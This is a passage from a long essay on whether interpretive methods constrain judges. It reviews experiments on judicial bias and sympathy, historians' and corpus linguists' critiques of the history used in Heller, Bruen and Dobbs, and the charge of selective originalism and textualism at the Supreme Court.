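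They ran one experiment with undergraduates and another with undergraduates and law students, using mock newspaper articles about discrimination disputes. They concluded that "legal training did not appear to attenuate motivated perceptions". If the same is true of judges, it is a problem for Strauss, who relies on precedent to restrain them, because cases that reach a supreme court often involve moderately similar precedents. It is equally a problem for *Bruen*, under which judges must decide how closely an old gun law resembles a modern one.

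### Judges and political identity

Law students have had only a year or two of the training that is supposed to constrain judges. Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, therefore gave the same two problems to 253 state judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. They measured political outlook with four questions about equality and the role of government, which they asked last so that these would not influence answers to the problems.

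In one problem, a statute banned "depositing" junk or debris in a wildlife preserve, and the defendants had left 400 refillable water containers in a desert preserve near the Mexican border. Half the participants read that the defendants were aid workers who had left the water for people entering the country illegally. The other half read that they were construction workers building a border fence who meant to drink the water themselves.

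In the other problem, a police officer had warned a family planning centre that a job applicant was an activist from the opposite side of the abortion debate. The centre supported abortion rights in one version and opposed abortion in the other. The statute made it a crime to "knowingly violate" a ban on disclosing confidential information, and the officer said he had not known about the ban.

Both changes affected the public's judgments, though neither has any bearing on what the statutes mean. Among people who favoured traditional hierarchy and individual responsibility, 77% found a violation when the defendants were helping migrants and 41% when they were building the fence, a difference of 36 percentage points. Among people who favoured equality and collective responsibility, 52% found a violation by the aid workers and 74% by the fence builders, a difference of 22 points in the opposite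 direction. On average, people were 29 points more likely to find a violation when that suited their side. The table gives this figure for each group, with a 95% margin of error for the average.

| Group | Water containers | Police officer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 29 | 16 | 22 ± 6 |
| Law students | 8 | 15 | 12 ± 14 |
| Lawyers | −1 | 5 | 2 ± 14 |
| Judges | −6 | −5 | −5 ± 12 |

The judges showed no sign of favouring their own side. Kahan and colleagues calculate that their results are about twenty times more likely if judges have no such bias than if they have one of 10 points. The results are only about three times more likely with no bias than with a bias of 5 points, so a small bias remains possible. The estimate for law students is too imprecise to distinguish no bias from a bias as large as the public's.

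These judges were divided over the risks of climate change and legal marijuana in much the same way as the public. Kahan and colleagues conclude that professional training protects judges from political bias only when they are doing legal work. They call this protection "situation sense", Llewellyn's term for a trained lawyer's ability to recognize what kind of case she is looking at. General analytical ability is an unlikely explanation, because other studies have found that people who have more of it are more polarized on such issues. The result is also evidence against Duncan Kennedy's idea that legal skill mainly helps a judge get around the law, at least for simple problems like these.

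The problems may not have been hard enough to test the judges. The wording of the statutes was ambiguous, but large majorities of judges and lawyers thought the officer was guilty and the people who left the water were not, whichever version they read. Among lawyers with opposed views on abortion, between 82% and 95% of each group found the officer guilty. When professionals agree this much, an experiment can detect little effect of their politics. In that respect, the problems are more like the case of the Black bartender than that of the woman bartender.

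Kahan and colleagues also kept the law the same throughout, so they could show that political identity did not sway the judges, but they could not show that the law did. The judges might have agreed because most of them think a police officer ought to know the rules. Holste and Spamann (2025) make this point more generally in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*. If a non-legal factor has little or no effect, much of judges' behaviour is still unexplained and could be due to law or to something else, so a researcher has to vary the law to measure its influence.

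Political outlook did affect judges in an earlier experiment on a constitutional question. As Kahan and colleagues describe it, Richard Redding and Dickon Reppucci showed judges and law students research on whether the death penalty deters crime. Politics affected whether the students would admit the research as evidence, but not whether the judges would. In both groups, though, politics was correlated with whether they would treat the research as decisive in ruling on whether the death penalty was constitutional.

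Kahan and colleagues don't count this as bias, because the constitutional question calls for moral judgment, on which judges may legitimately differ. That is a reasonable defence of the judges' honesty, but it doesn't support Scalia's position, because he used the death penalty as his main example of a question that judges should not decide by their own values.

### Sympathy and precedent

Sympathy, as well as politics, can sway judges. Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie (2015), in *Heart Versus Head*, gave judges cases in which a litigant was either more or less sympathetic. In one, a defendant claimed protection under a medical marijuana law. More judges accepted his medical evidence when he was a married accountant with three children than when he was an unemployed 19-year-old on probation for beating his former girlfriend. In another, bankruptcy judges were more willing to cancel a student's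 credit card debt if she had spent the money caring for her mother, who had cancer, than if she had spent it on a beach holiday. Liberal and conservative judges reacted alike.

Kahan and colleagues object that some of these details were legally relevant. The law required a "debilitating" condition, and the accountant had severe pain from bone cancer, while the 19-year-old had occasional mild seizures. In the bankruptcy case, the judge had to decide whether the student had meant to defraud the card company, and her purchases are some evidence of her intent. Judges who favoured the sympathetic party may simply have been applying the law.

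Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, directly compared the effects of sympathy and precedent. They adapted a real war crimes appeal from an international tribunal and gave 31 US federal judges (32 in their first report) 55 minutes to read the briefs and decide. The four versions of the case combined a precedent that weakly favoured either the defendant or the prosecution with a defendant who was either sympathetic or unsympathetic in legally irrelevant ways.

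Law professors asked to predict the results expected the precedent to matter more. It had no detectable effect, while the rate at which judges upheld the conviction differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and policy considerations but did not mention the defendant's personal characteristics. This is some of the most direct evidence that judges rationalize their decisions after the fact, and it strengthens the objection to citation-based studies such as Cross's.

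However, only about 15 judges saw each defendant, so the margin of error on the 45-point difference is roughly 30 points either way. Sympathy very probably mattered, but its effect could have been much smaller than the estimate. With so few judges, the experiment would also usually have missed a 20-point effect of precedent.

In *Judges in the Lab* (2021), Spamann and colleagues ran a larger version of the experiment with 299 judges from Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States. They could barely detect an effect of precedent, and estimated it to be smaller than the effect of the defendant's irrelevant characteristics. Precedent did not matter noticeably more to judges from common-law countries, where it is supposed to be binding, than to those from civil-law countries. The larger sample makes chance a much less plausible explanation for the weak effect.

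Elite American law students reacted in the opposite way. In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024), Spamann and Klöhn gave the appeal to 91 of them and found that the precedent strongly affected their decisions but sympathy did not. One possible explanation is that law schools grade students on how well they apply precedents, while judges learn over years on the bench to look for a fair result and then justify it.

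In Kahan's study, students appeared more biased than judges, but in Spamann and Klöhn's they appeared less biased. A result for students could therefore overstate or understate how closely judges follow the law, depending on the task. This makes the experiments by Furgeson and colleagues and by Braman and Nelson harder to interpret.

### A test of rules and standards

Judges do not always side with the more sympathetic party. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car accident case that depended on which state's law applied. They varied which outcome the law favoured, which party was more sympathetic, and whether the law took the form of a rule or a standard. Under a rule, judges might always have to apply the law of the state where the accident happened, while under a standard they might have to apply the law of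 the state most closely connected to the dispute.

Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law affected decisions at all or that rules constrained judges more than standards did. They also found no effect of sympathy. Many lawyers would expect rules to constrain judges more, because rules leave them less to weigh. Originalists and textualists often make a similar argument against means-end scrutiny and appeals to a statute's purpose.

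With about 30 judges on each side of a comparison, the margin of error is around 25 percentage points, so the law could have had a moderate effect. Still, the judges had a clear legal question, realistic materials and nearly an hour to work, so it is striking that they did not respond to the law more strongly. Holste and Spamann call the effect of law in such experiments puzzlingly weak.

### Why the results seem to conflict

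Kahan's experiment and Spamann and Klöhn's measured different things, so judges can seem to be good lawyers in the first and poor ones in the second. If 80% of both liberal and conservative judges upheld the conviction of a hateful defendant, and 35% of both groups upheld the conviction of a remorseful one, sympathy would change the result by 45 points but the ideological gap would be zero. Kahan's measure would also be zero, because it detects only people of opposed views moving in opposite directions. Judges can therefore be free of political bias in a case and still not be following the law.

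The legal materials differed too. Most of Kahan's judges saw one reading of each statute as the natural one, so they had a professional answer to rely on. Spamann and Klöhn deliberately used a weak precedent, which a judge could set aside without embarrassment. Training may neutralize political identity when lawyers broadly agree on the answer, while sympathy may determine decisions when the law favors neither side strongly. Klerman and Spamann's results don't fit this explanation neatly, since neither law nor sympathy had a clear effect on their judges.

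None of these experiments comes close to reproducing a constitutional case in the Supreme Court. The judges worked alone, without clerks or colleagues to point out a weak argument, and nobody went to prison or lost money because of what they decided. Judges who have to defend their reasoning to colleagues and publish it might follow the law more closely than they did in the laboratory, but they might also follow their politics more closely when the result matters to people they care about, as Kennedy's account predicts. The judges were also volunteers, and those who sign up for a study of legal reasoning may take unusual pride in their own reasoning.

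Kahan's result is particularly hard to apply to the Supreme Court, because his participants were state judges, while presidents choose justices partly for their views on the questions that divide the parties. It is reassuring that most judges can set aside their feelings about migrants when reading a littering law, but this is weak evidence of how the justices will vote on abortion.

### Assigning a method at random

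No researcher in these experiments told the judges which interpretive method to use. Klerman and Spamann came closest by varying the form of the law, but that law concerned car accidents and did not give judges a method for reading a constitution. In a direct test, researchers would give the same constitutional case to judges of both parties, and instruct half of them to follow original meaning and the other half to follow precedent and present values. They would then compare the ideological gap within each half.

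Random assignment is especially useful here because people who choose their own method tend to choose one that suits their politics. In *Profiling Originalism*, Greene, Ansolabehere and Persily found in surveys of the American public that conservative positions on political issues predicted a preference for originalism, as did moral traditionalism, libertarian attitudes and concern for the rule of law. If originalists vote differently from other people, any of these traits could be the reason.

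The closest experiment is *How People Reason About Stare Decisis* (2026), which used members of the public recruited online. Participants first answered questions about their politics and their views on precedent. Later, one group read statements by Supreme Court justices who fully supported relying on precedent, a second read statements giving it only qualified support, and a third read nothing about it. All three groups then evaluated cases. The weight given to precedent is an important part of any interpretive method, so this design can show whether a stated view of precedent changes people's decisions and brings liberals and conservatives closer together.

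The experiment can't show how a trained judge would respond. Reading a justice's praise of precedent is also weaker than being told to follow it, since a participant may remember the statement and disagree with it. Running the same experiment with originalism would be harder because participants may not understand the method. PsyPost's *Most Americans don't actually understand the judicial philosophies they endorse* reports on a survey of 1,000 adults and 483 legal professionals. If laypeople have a poor grasp of the method they already favour, they are unlikely to apply an unfamiliar one well after reading a paragraph about it.

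The direct test would require many judges. Suppose Republican and Democratic appointees are 20 percentage points apart under one method and 10 points apart under the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the two gaps differ, a researcher would need about 3,000 judges deciding one case each, roughly fifty times as many as Klerman and Spamann recruited. Asking each judge to decide several cases would reduce the number, but a judge asked to decide one case as an originalist and the next as a living constitutionalist may guess what the experiment is about.

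## Law office history: checking judges' use of the past

Anyone with access to the archives can check what a judge has written about the past, whereas assigning interpretive methods to judges at random would take thousands of judges. These archival checks are the main test of Baude's external constraint.

### Kelly's complaint

The best-known complaint about judges' use of history comes from the historian Alfred Kelly. In *Clio and the Court* (1965), he accused the Supreme Court of "law-office history", by which he meant selecting evidence that favours one's position without regard to contrary evidence or to whether the selected evidence is relevant. Sherry (1997), in *Using and Misusing History*, credits him with coining the term. Lawyers routinely select evidence this way for their clients, but a judge who does so presents an advocate's selection as a finding about what happened. Kelly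 had done the same when he helped prepare the historical argument against school segregation in *Brown*, and he later admitted that the team had stressed helpful facts and passed over the others.

Kelly mainly criticized the liberal Warren Court. In *Wesberry v. Sanders* (1964), for example, the Court required a state's congressional districts to have roughly equal populations. Justice Hugo Black's majority opinion relied on speeches about equal representation at the Constitutional Convention. Justice John Marshall Harlan replied in dissent that the speakers had been discussing how to divide seats among the states, so their speeches were little evidence of how a state should draw its districts.

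According to Richards's article, also called *Clio and the Court*, Kelly likened this use of history to that in the days of *Dred Scott* and *Lochner*. In *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), Chief Justice Roger Taney claimed that the founding generation had not regarded Black people as possible citizens. A dissenter pointed out that free Black men could vote in five states when the Constitution was ratified. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), a conservative majority struck down a limit on bakers' working hours. These judges had very different politics, and all of them wrote before modern originalism emerged in the 1970s and 1980s. Law office history is therefore older than originalism, but originalism makes the problem more serious because an originalist's historical claims are meant to decide the case.

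### The same record in *Heller*

*District of Columbia v. Heller* is a good case to check because the majority and the main dissent both argued from the founding era and had few precedents to rely on. According to *Stevens, J., Dissenting*, federal courts had gone more than two centuries without striking down a law under the Second Amendment. The District had banned handguns in 1976. Dick Heller, a special policeman, carried a gun to guard a federal building, but the city refused to let him register one for his home.

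The amendment begins "A well regulated Militia, being necessary to the security of a free State" and goes on to protect "the right of the people to keep and bear Arms". Scalia, writing for five justices, found an individual right to have a gun for purposes such as self-defence. John Paul Stevens, writing for four, found a right connected with service in a militia. The table shows how each opinion used the main evidence.

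| Evidence | Scalia | Stevens |
|---|---|---|
| The opening words about a militia | They announce a purpose but do not limit the right | They tell the reader what the right is for |
| "The right of the people" | The First and Fourth Amendments use these words for individual rights | People assemble and petition together, and the Fourth Amendment protects a different kind of interest |
| "Bear arms" | It meant carrying a weapon, and was clearly a military idiom only when followed by "against" | It was a familiar idiom for military service |
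| Pennsylvania's 1776 right to bear arms "for the defence of themselves and the state" | People could bear arms for private self-defence | Drafters mentioned self-defence when they wanted to protect it, and Congress did not |
| A draft clause excusing religious objectors from bearing arms, which Congress dropped | Quakers objected to all violence, so the clause does not make the phrase military | The clause was about military service, so the phrase was too |

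Both justices could use the Pennsylvania clause without misquoting it. They disagreed about whether Congress's silence on self-defence meant anything, and historical research may never settle that. Specialists also disagree about what the clause meant. The historian Nathan Kozuskanich argued that it guaranteed only a right to take part in the militia, and *The Keystone of the Second Amendment* (2010) is a long reply to him. Scalia's claim about "bear arms" is easier to check because it concerns how people used the phrase.

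### Searching for "bear arms"

Since *Heller*, researchers have gained access to much larger collections of old texts. The Corpus of Founding Era American English contains more than 100,000 texts from 1760 to 1799, and a companion collection covers earlier English writing.

Baron (2019), in *Corpus Evidence Illuminates the Meaning of Bear Arms*, examined about 1,300 uses of the phrase in the two collections. After allowing for duplicates, he counted roughly 900 that referred to war, soldiering or other armed action by a group, and only seven that were ambiguous or non-military. He considered only one of those seven clearly non-military, a translation from French about an ape that knows how to bear arms and defend itself with clubs.

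Baron had taken a side in *Heller* as lead author of a linguists' brief supporting the handgun ban. But Phillips and Blackman (2021), in *Corpus Linguistics and Heller*, reached a similar result about the phrase, and they had no obvious reason to embarrass Scalia. Blackman had earlier argued for extending the right to keep and bear arms to the states. Phillips and Blackman searched the founding-era collection for words near "arms" and had people classify the passages independently. The ranges in the table show how much the classifiers differed.

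| Word near "arms" | Passages | Military or collective | Individual | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bear" | 100 | 89–93% | 3–5% | 3–6% |
| "Keep" (by what the arms were for) | 39 | 72–85% | 15–26% | Not a category |
| "Right" | 46 | 35–39% | 24–37% | 24–28% |

The sample gives little support to Scalia's claim about "against". The word followed "bear arms" in only 9% of the sample, so at least 80 of the 100 passages used the phrase in a military sense without it. *Corpora and the Second Amendment*, a series of posts by Neal Goldfarb, likewise found very little evidence for the meaning that the *Heller* majority called natural.

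The passages about rights are more relevant to the amendment, and they favour neither side. They are also harder to classify. Of the 46 passages, one person put 17 in the individual category and another put 11 there, although neither was arguing a case in court.

Phillips and Blackman then had to get from these frequencies to the meaning of the whole clause. Adding up the usual sense of each phrase would give a collective right. They preferred to interpret each phrase in light of the others, and concluded that the clause most likely covered both a collective and an individual right. Coan and Surden would expect the researcher to rely on judgment again at a step like this, after the counting is done.

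Phillips and Blackman also graded the justices, giving Stevens a B+ and Scalia a D for "bear arms". But Stevens got an F for saying that "keep and bear arms" was a single unit, since the search found no sign that people used it that way. On "the right of the people", about 60% of uses were collective and 20% individual, yet Scalia got the better grade because Stevens had been too certain. Phillips and Blackman thought the whole question was much closer than either justice had admitted.

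### Whether counting can settle the meaning

Smith and Peterson (2023) reply that the *Heller* majority had already rejected counting military and non-military uses. Scalia wrote, reasonably, that a phrase can be common in one context without being limited to it. Most written references to boarding a plane are probably about commercial flights, but people board private jets too. Similarly, people in the founding era may have used "bear arms" mostly in writing about war because they wrote a great deal about war.

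Researchers could run a better test by collecting passages about people who carried guns to hunt or to protect themselves, and counting how often the writers called this bearing arms. Baron cites a Tennessee judge who wrote in 1840 that a man might hunt deer with a rifle every day for forty years and nobody would say that he had "borne arms".

The Court treated the frequency of a word's meaning differently in *Taniguchi v. Kan Pacific Saipan* (2012). It held that a law letting winning parties recover the cost of "interpreters" did not cover people who translate documents, because the word usually refers to someone who translates speech. All five justices from the *Heller* majority joined that opinion, even though they had accepted an unusual meaning in *Heller*. One could try to reconcile the two decisions, for instance by arguing that courts should read a constitutional right more broadly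 than a rule about costs, but Baron thinks the justices choose whichever approach they need.

The lack of a large database does not fully excuse Scalia's mistake. Baron reports that the historian Saul Cornell had already found more than 100 uses of the phrase in a smaller collection, 96% of them military. The linguists made the same point in their brief to the Court, and Phillips and Blackman say Scalia described the brief's evidence inaccurately.

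### Surety laws in *Bruen*

Historians raised similar objections when *Bruen* made history the test for all gun laws. One dispute was about surety laws, which several states copied from a Massachusetts statute of 1836. Under these laws, anyone who reasonably feared that a person carrying a pistol would hurt someone could complain to a magistrate. If the person carrying it had no particular reason to fear an attack, the magistrate could order him to post a bond as a promise to keep the peace.

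Thomas read these laws as assuming a right to carry a gun in public. The shopkeeper needed no permission, faced no restriction until somebody complained, and could keep carrying the pistol after posting the bond. Justice Stephen Breyer, in dissent, read them as restrictions on people who went armed without a special need, which made them a precedent for New York's rule. Eric Ruben and Cornell had made a similar argument in 2015.

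Each reading is right about part of the statute. Like New York's law, the statute singled out people who had no special reason to go armed, but it restricted them much less. How much that difference matters depends on how closely the old law has to resemble the new one, which can't be settled by historical evidence.

Thomas also found little evidence that anyone had enforced the surety laws. Historians object that this proves little, because local magistrates handled surety complaints and many of their records are lost or hard to search. But *Bruen* puts the burden of proof on the state, so a gap in the records counts against the gun law.

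### Abortion statutes in *Dobbs*

In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), the Court overruled *Roe v. Wade* and held that the Constitution does not protect a right to abortion. Samuel Alito's majority opinion relied on precedents that protect unlisted rights only if they are "deeply rooted" in the nation's history and tradition. As Richard Fallon points out in *Selective Originalism and Judicial Role Morality*, the opinion did not rest on the original meaning of the Fourteenth Amendment, though many commentators called the decision originalist. Bad history in *Dobbs* would therefore count against history-and-tradition tests more than against originalism.

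The two main associations of American historians had told the Court that the common law did not punish abortion before quickening, the point when a woman first feels the fetus move, usually in the fourth or fifth month. They said that many American states kept this rule well into the nineteenth century. Alito answered that a state may leave something legal without anyone believing there is a constitutional right to it. This is a fair answer if the question is whether people recognized a right, but less convincing if the question is what Americans were traditionally free to do. The majority had to choose between these questions before it could use the history.

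Alito also wrote that by 1868, 28 of the 37 states had made abortion a crime, even early in pregnancy. Aaron Tang, a law professor, argued that about a dozen of the 28 still allowed it before quickening. If he is right, the share of states with a ban throughout pregnancy falls from about three-quarters to fewer than half. John Finnis and Robert George, who defend the Court's account, read the same statutes as covering all of pregnancy. The two sides agree on what would count as an error and can argue about it state by state. Even if correct, Tang's count would not refute Alito's separate point that no state had recognized a right to abortion.

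### How bad history gets into opinions

Judges do little of the historical research themselves. The parties and outsiders who file friend-of-the-court briefs supply much of it, and nearly all of them want one side to win. Kopel (2014) counts 67 such briefs in *Heller*, which would be about 2,000 pages at thirty pages each. A justice who read them all would still have seen mainly what advocates had selected. As Strauss observed, she also has to decide the case even if the record is unclear, whereas Phillips and Blackman can conclude that the evidence points both ways.

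Fallon argues that the Supreme Court cannot practically do serious historical research in every constitutional case. The justices have too many cases to absorb the scholarship and no training as historians, and new evidence about the Constitution's drafting and adoption keeps appearing. Relying on the parties does not solve the problem, because their briefs may be superficial or inept. Thomas wrote in *Bruen* that courts may decide a case on "the historical record compiled by the parties". Fallon finds this plausible for lower courts but dangerous for the Supreme Court, whose decisions bind every other court in the country. For example, if New York's lawyers missed a relevant statute, the decision would still bind California.

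The Court could do careful history in only a few cases each year. It could also ask the parties for more research, as it did in *Brown*. This would answer the objection about time, but originalist justices would still need a rule for when to do the history, and Fallon doubts they have one.

### How originalists reply

Some originalists say historians criticize judges for failing to answer a question the judges never asked. William Baude and Stephen Sachs argue that an originalist needs to know what the law was, which is narrower than what people at the time believed, wanted or feared. This argument rebuts some of the criticism of *Dobbs*. Historians pointed out that doctors had campaigned for the nineteenth-century abortion bans, partly out of worry about immigrants' birth rates. The doctors' motives matter a great deal in a history of abortion, but a statute passed for a bad reason was still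 the law. The argument does not rebut Tang's count of the statutes or support Scalia's claim about "against", because both concern facts that the judges themselves treated as relevant.

Another reply is that the remedy for bad history is better history. The text searches support this, since Phillips helped to create the founding-era collection, and he and Blackman published their data so that others could repeat the work. But better history can also make the answer less clear. Although each side in *Heller* had been confident about what the words meant, two scholars sympathetic to originalism thought after the searches that the language alone could support either side. A judge who wants to follow the method then has to rely on something else, such as a presumption about who must prove what.

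Originalists also point out that their opponents misuse evidence. Kelly's examples from the Warren Court support this, as does Stevens's grade of F. Historians have misused evidence too. Michael Bellesiles won the Bancroft Prize, a leading award for American history, for *Arming America* (2000), which claimed among other things that early governments kept guns in communal stores for people's private use. He later lost the prize because of evidence that he had falsified some of his research. These examples show that originalists are not the only people who write law office history, but they do not show that originalism prevents it, which Scalia's promise of restraint requires.

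### What an error says about motive

Scalia's mistakes helped the gun owner and Stevens's helped the city. This is weak evidence that either justice shaped his account of the history to fit the result he wanted, because honest mistakes can produce the same pattern. Suppose a judge with no view on guns misreads an old statute as protecting them. The mistake makes her more likely to vote for the gun owner, and if she does, her opinion will contain an error that favours the side she voted for. The evidence of motive would be stronger if a judge's errors kept favouring her politics across many unrelated cases, including cases where the real history supported the other side.

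Critics' lists of errors cannot show this by themselves, because people look hardest for mistakes in opinions they dislike. Phillips and Blackman checked both sides' claims against the same texts, so their grades are more useful, but the grades cover only one case.

How a judge handles contrary evidence is more revealing than a mistake alone. Haste might explain why Scalia drew too much from a few examples of "bear arms against". It explains less well why he misdescribed a brief he had read closely enough to answer, or why five justices treated frequency differently in *Taniguchi*. Motivated reasoning is consistent with both, though an honest disagreement about what the linguists had proved is also possible.

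The Court's response to the searches also suggests that exposing an error in a ruling may achieve little. Bellesiles lost his prize when other scholars exposed his errors, but *Heller* is still the law. According to Reason, the historian and law professor Alison LaCroix and three linguists submitted their findings on "bear arms" to the Court in *Bruen*, the New York case. The majority kept *Heller*'s reading anyway and built its new test on it.

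## Selective originalism and the choice of method

Good history can restrain a judge only in the cases where she consults it. If she can turn to precedent whenever the history supports a result she dislikes, she may apply each method honestly and still get the results she wants. Critics use the term "selective originalism" for relying on original meaning in some cases but not others without a stated rule for choosing.

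An invented example shows how much freedom the choice can give. Suppose original meaning and precedent each give a clear answer in 100 cases. Both favour the conservative side in 25 cases and the liberal side in another 25. They conflict in the other 50, and original meaning favours the conservative side in 25 of those. The table shows how often each judge rules for the conservative side.

| How the judge picks a method | Conservative judge | Liberal judge | Gap, in points |
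|---|---|---|---|
| Original meaning every time | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Precedent every time | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Whichever suits her politics | 75% | 25% | 50 |

The gap in the last row equals the share of cases in which the two methods conflict. A historian checking these judges' opinions would find no mistakes, because neither judge misreads a source.

### Scalia's exceptions

In his lecture defending originalism, published in 1989, Scalia admitted that "in a crunch I may prove a faint-hearted originalist". His example was a state law that punished crimes with public flogging. He could not imagine himself or any other federal judge upholding the law, even if historians proved that nobody in 1791 would have considered flogging cruel and unusual, and even if no precedent had forbidden it.

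Scalia saw that this was a problem for his theory. An originalist could say that the framers meant the meaning of "cruel and unusual" to change with the times, but Scalia knew of no historical evidence for that. He argued that a judge who simply assumes such an intention for this clause could just as well assume it for due process or equal protection. The only difference between a faint-hearted originalist and a moderate nonoriginalist, he wrote, would then be that the originalist makes up an original intention to justify himself.

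He later took the admission back. In a 2013 interview with New York magazine, he said that a law permitting flogging would be "immensely stupid, but it is not unconstitutional". *Justice Scalia Repudiates “Fainthearted” Originalism* (2013), a blog post that quotes the interview, notes that he had said something similar in 2011 and that he did not promise always to vote in line with original meaning. Neither the admission nor the retraction had any practical consequence for him, since he had said in the lecture that he could not imagine such a case arising.

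Scalia's exception for precedent mattered much more. Law & Liberty's *Justice Scalia, Fainthearted Originalism, and Nonoriginalist Precedent* distinguishes rejecting an original meaning as morally unacceptable from following precedents that depart from it, and concludes that Scalia retracted only the first exception. In *Interviewing Scalia*, Totenberg (2012) reports that he answered "Many many, many" when she asked whether he would let stand many decisions that he would not have reached.

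Randy Barnett argued in 2006 that Scalia had left himself three ways to avoid an originalist result he disliked. He could say that the text was too vague to serve as a rule, or that precedent had already departed from the original meaning. If neither excuse was available, he could decline to be an originalist in that case. Barnett concluded that Scalia was not an originalist.

The first two exceptions could still be part of a consistent method. A judge who set aside every clause she considered too vague, whichever side benefited, would be following a rule. The third exception is limited only by the judge's own sense of what is intolerable, which Scalia had hoped originalism would keep out of constitutional law.

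### How often original meaning decides a case

Fallon and two research assistants read the opinions in all sixty cases that the Supreme Court decided on the merits in its 2021–22 Term. Twenty-two of the cases raised a disputed constitutional question. The researchers counted an opinion as originalist if the justice writing it spent more than a paragraph on a provision's history in order to find its original meaning, or claimed to be looking for that meaning. Five majority opinions qualified, and in three more cases a concurrence or dissent did. The share was low even though the term included *Bruen* and the Court was attracting attention for its use of history.

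One term is a small sample, and Fallon accepts that other readers might classify some opinions differently. An originalist may also join an opinion based on precedent because her colleagues would not support an originalist one. Fallon cites Lawrence Rosenthal's figures on individual votes. While Scalia was on the Court, he voted on originalist grounds in about 19% of the cases that settled a disputed Fourth Amendment question, and Thomas did so in about 16%.

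Low numbers alone do not show that the justices were opportunistic. Fallon does not call a justice selective for following a precedent when stare decisis requires it, or for ignoring a historical argument that neither side made. His better evidence comes from cases in which another justice made a historical argument and the originalists did not answer it.

One example is *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), in which the Court effectively ended the use of race in university admissions. Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that the Fourteenth Amendment originally allowed such policies, and cited post-Civil War laws that provided money specifically for Black citizens. Chief Justice Roberts's majority opinion, joined by the other five conservatives, relied less on original history than the dissent did and did not discuss those laws. Justice Thomas wrote separately to argue that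 original meaning supported the result, but no other justice joined him. Respect for precedent is a poor explanation for the others' silence, because the Court was departing from decisions that had let universities consider race.

In 2021 the Court took two approaches, a few months apart, to who may sue in federal court. In *Uzuegbunam v. Preczewski*, Thomas relied on founding-era cases to let a plaintiff seek nominal damages for a past violation of his rights, and seven justices joined him. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, he relied on founding-era practice in a dissent that favoured consumers suing a credit-reporting company. The other five conservatives, four of whom had joined his opinion in *Uzuegbunam*, ruled against most of the consumers on the basis of modern precedents and did not try to refute his reading of the older sources.

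In his opinion in *McDonald v. City of Chicago* (2010), Samuel Alito relied on precedent to hold that the right to bear arms applies against the states, but on original meaning to determine what the right covers. In *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018), he criticized a union for "halfway originalism" and for wanting to apply the Constitution's supposed original meaning "only when it suits them".

The justices can also be selective about which appeals they hear. Fallon reports that reputable scholars consider paper money, Social Security and free lawyers for poor defendants hard to reconcile with the original Constitution, but the Court has shown no interest in revisiting these questions. Before she became a justice, Barrett defended this kind of restraint, writing that an originalist need not reopen such precedents on her own initiative and would be "foolhardy to go looking for trouble" if overruling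 them would cause harm. This is sensible advice, since hardly anyone wants a court to abolish paper money, but it means that the justices apply originalism only where they are willing to accept the consequences.

### Politics, method and their common causes

Post and Siegel (2006), in *Originalism as a Political Practice*, call originalism "the right's living constitution". According to the summary in *Some Realism About Originalism*, they trace it to efforts by the Reagan administration's Justice Department and the Rehnquist Court to roll back Warren Court decisions. University of Virginia School of Law's *Originalism Is Political, Not Judicial, Philosophy, Post Says* quotes Post describing originalism as "a vehicle to change the Constitution, not to preserve it in its original form". Siegel later applied the argument to *Dobbs* in *Memory Games*, stressing that originalism owes much of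 its authority to how presidents appoint judges.

This account would explain the selectivity. If conservatives adopted originalism to overturn liberal precedents, they would probably use it against those precedents and leave alone the nonoriginalist ones they like. Free speech law fits this prediction. Many historians think the founding generation allowed much more regulation of speech than the Court does now. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Court struck down a ban on corporate campaign advertising without basing its decision on original meaning. Stevens, a liberal, argued in dissent that the founders thought corporations had only the powers that legislatures gave them. Scalia replied in a concurrence that Stevens had not proved the First Amendment originally excluded people who chose to speak through a corporation.

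A method's political origins do not determine how it works once judges adopt it, and the same method can serve different causes. A speaker on the podcast Dissenting Opinions points out that liberals once had the more originalist position in the dispute over whether the Fourteenth Amendment applied the Bill of Rights to the states.

The survey by Greene and colleagues showed that method and politics are linked among the public too. They conclude that originalism is both a legal theory and a "political commodity", and that people also use it to express their cultural identity. In *Originalism in the American Mind* (2009), Ansolabehere and a co-author warned that question wording could affect the answers more than usual, because the subject is complicated and few people think about it.

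People may instead hold their political views and favour an interpretive method for the same reasons. Law & Liberty's *Partisanship versus Jurisprudence in Judicial Polarization* argues that conservatives like originalism because they distrust the discretionary power of elites and respect the achievements of the past. Someone with these attitudes might oppose federal regulation and favour originalism without choosing either to support the other. An essay published by the Heritage Foundation (2024) gives reasons for conservatives and libertarians to be originalists, but says that Americans of any politics should accept the strongest argument for originalism. The survey results can't be used to distinguish between the two explanations, since both predict that conservatives will prefer originalism.

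Selective use of originalism can help show whether shared reasons or politics better explains why most originalists are conservative. Shared reasons can explain the overlap, but not why an originalist justice would set the method aside when it favours the other side. Someone who distrusts judges' discretion should be especially reluctant to pick and choose. Fallon's examples therefore support the political account, at least for the justices. But he chose them to support the charge of selectivity, and *Partisanship versus Jurisprudence* claims that the most originalist justices "not infrequently" follow their method to liberal results. Neither side's examples show how often justices set the method aside or follow it to results the other side favours.

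Like the law students in the tax experiment, a justice who chooses her method by its results may not know she is doing it. Fallon thinks selective originalists sincerely feel bound by original meaning in the cases where they follow it.

### Selective textualism

In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court considered whether the Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency push power companies to move from coal to cleaner sources. The Act told the agency to set limits based on the "best system of emission reduction". The majority ruled against the agency under the major questions doctrine, which says an agency needs clear permission from Congress to settle a question of great economic or political importance. Justice Elena Kagan wrote in dissent that the Court "is textualist only when being so suits it", because she thought the words of the Act covered the plan.

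Barrett gave a textualist's answer in a concurrence the following year, arguing that the doctrine is part of reading words in context. In her example, a parent who hands a babysitter a credit card and tells her to make sure the children have fun has not approved a trip to a distant amusement park. This answer would be convincing if the justices also applied the doctrine to agencies whose goals they share.

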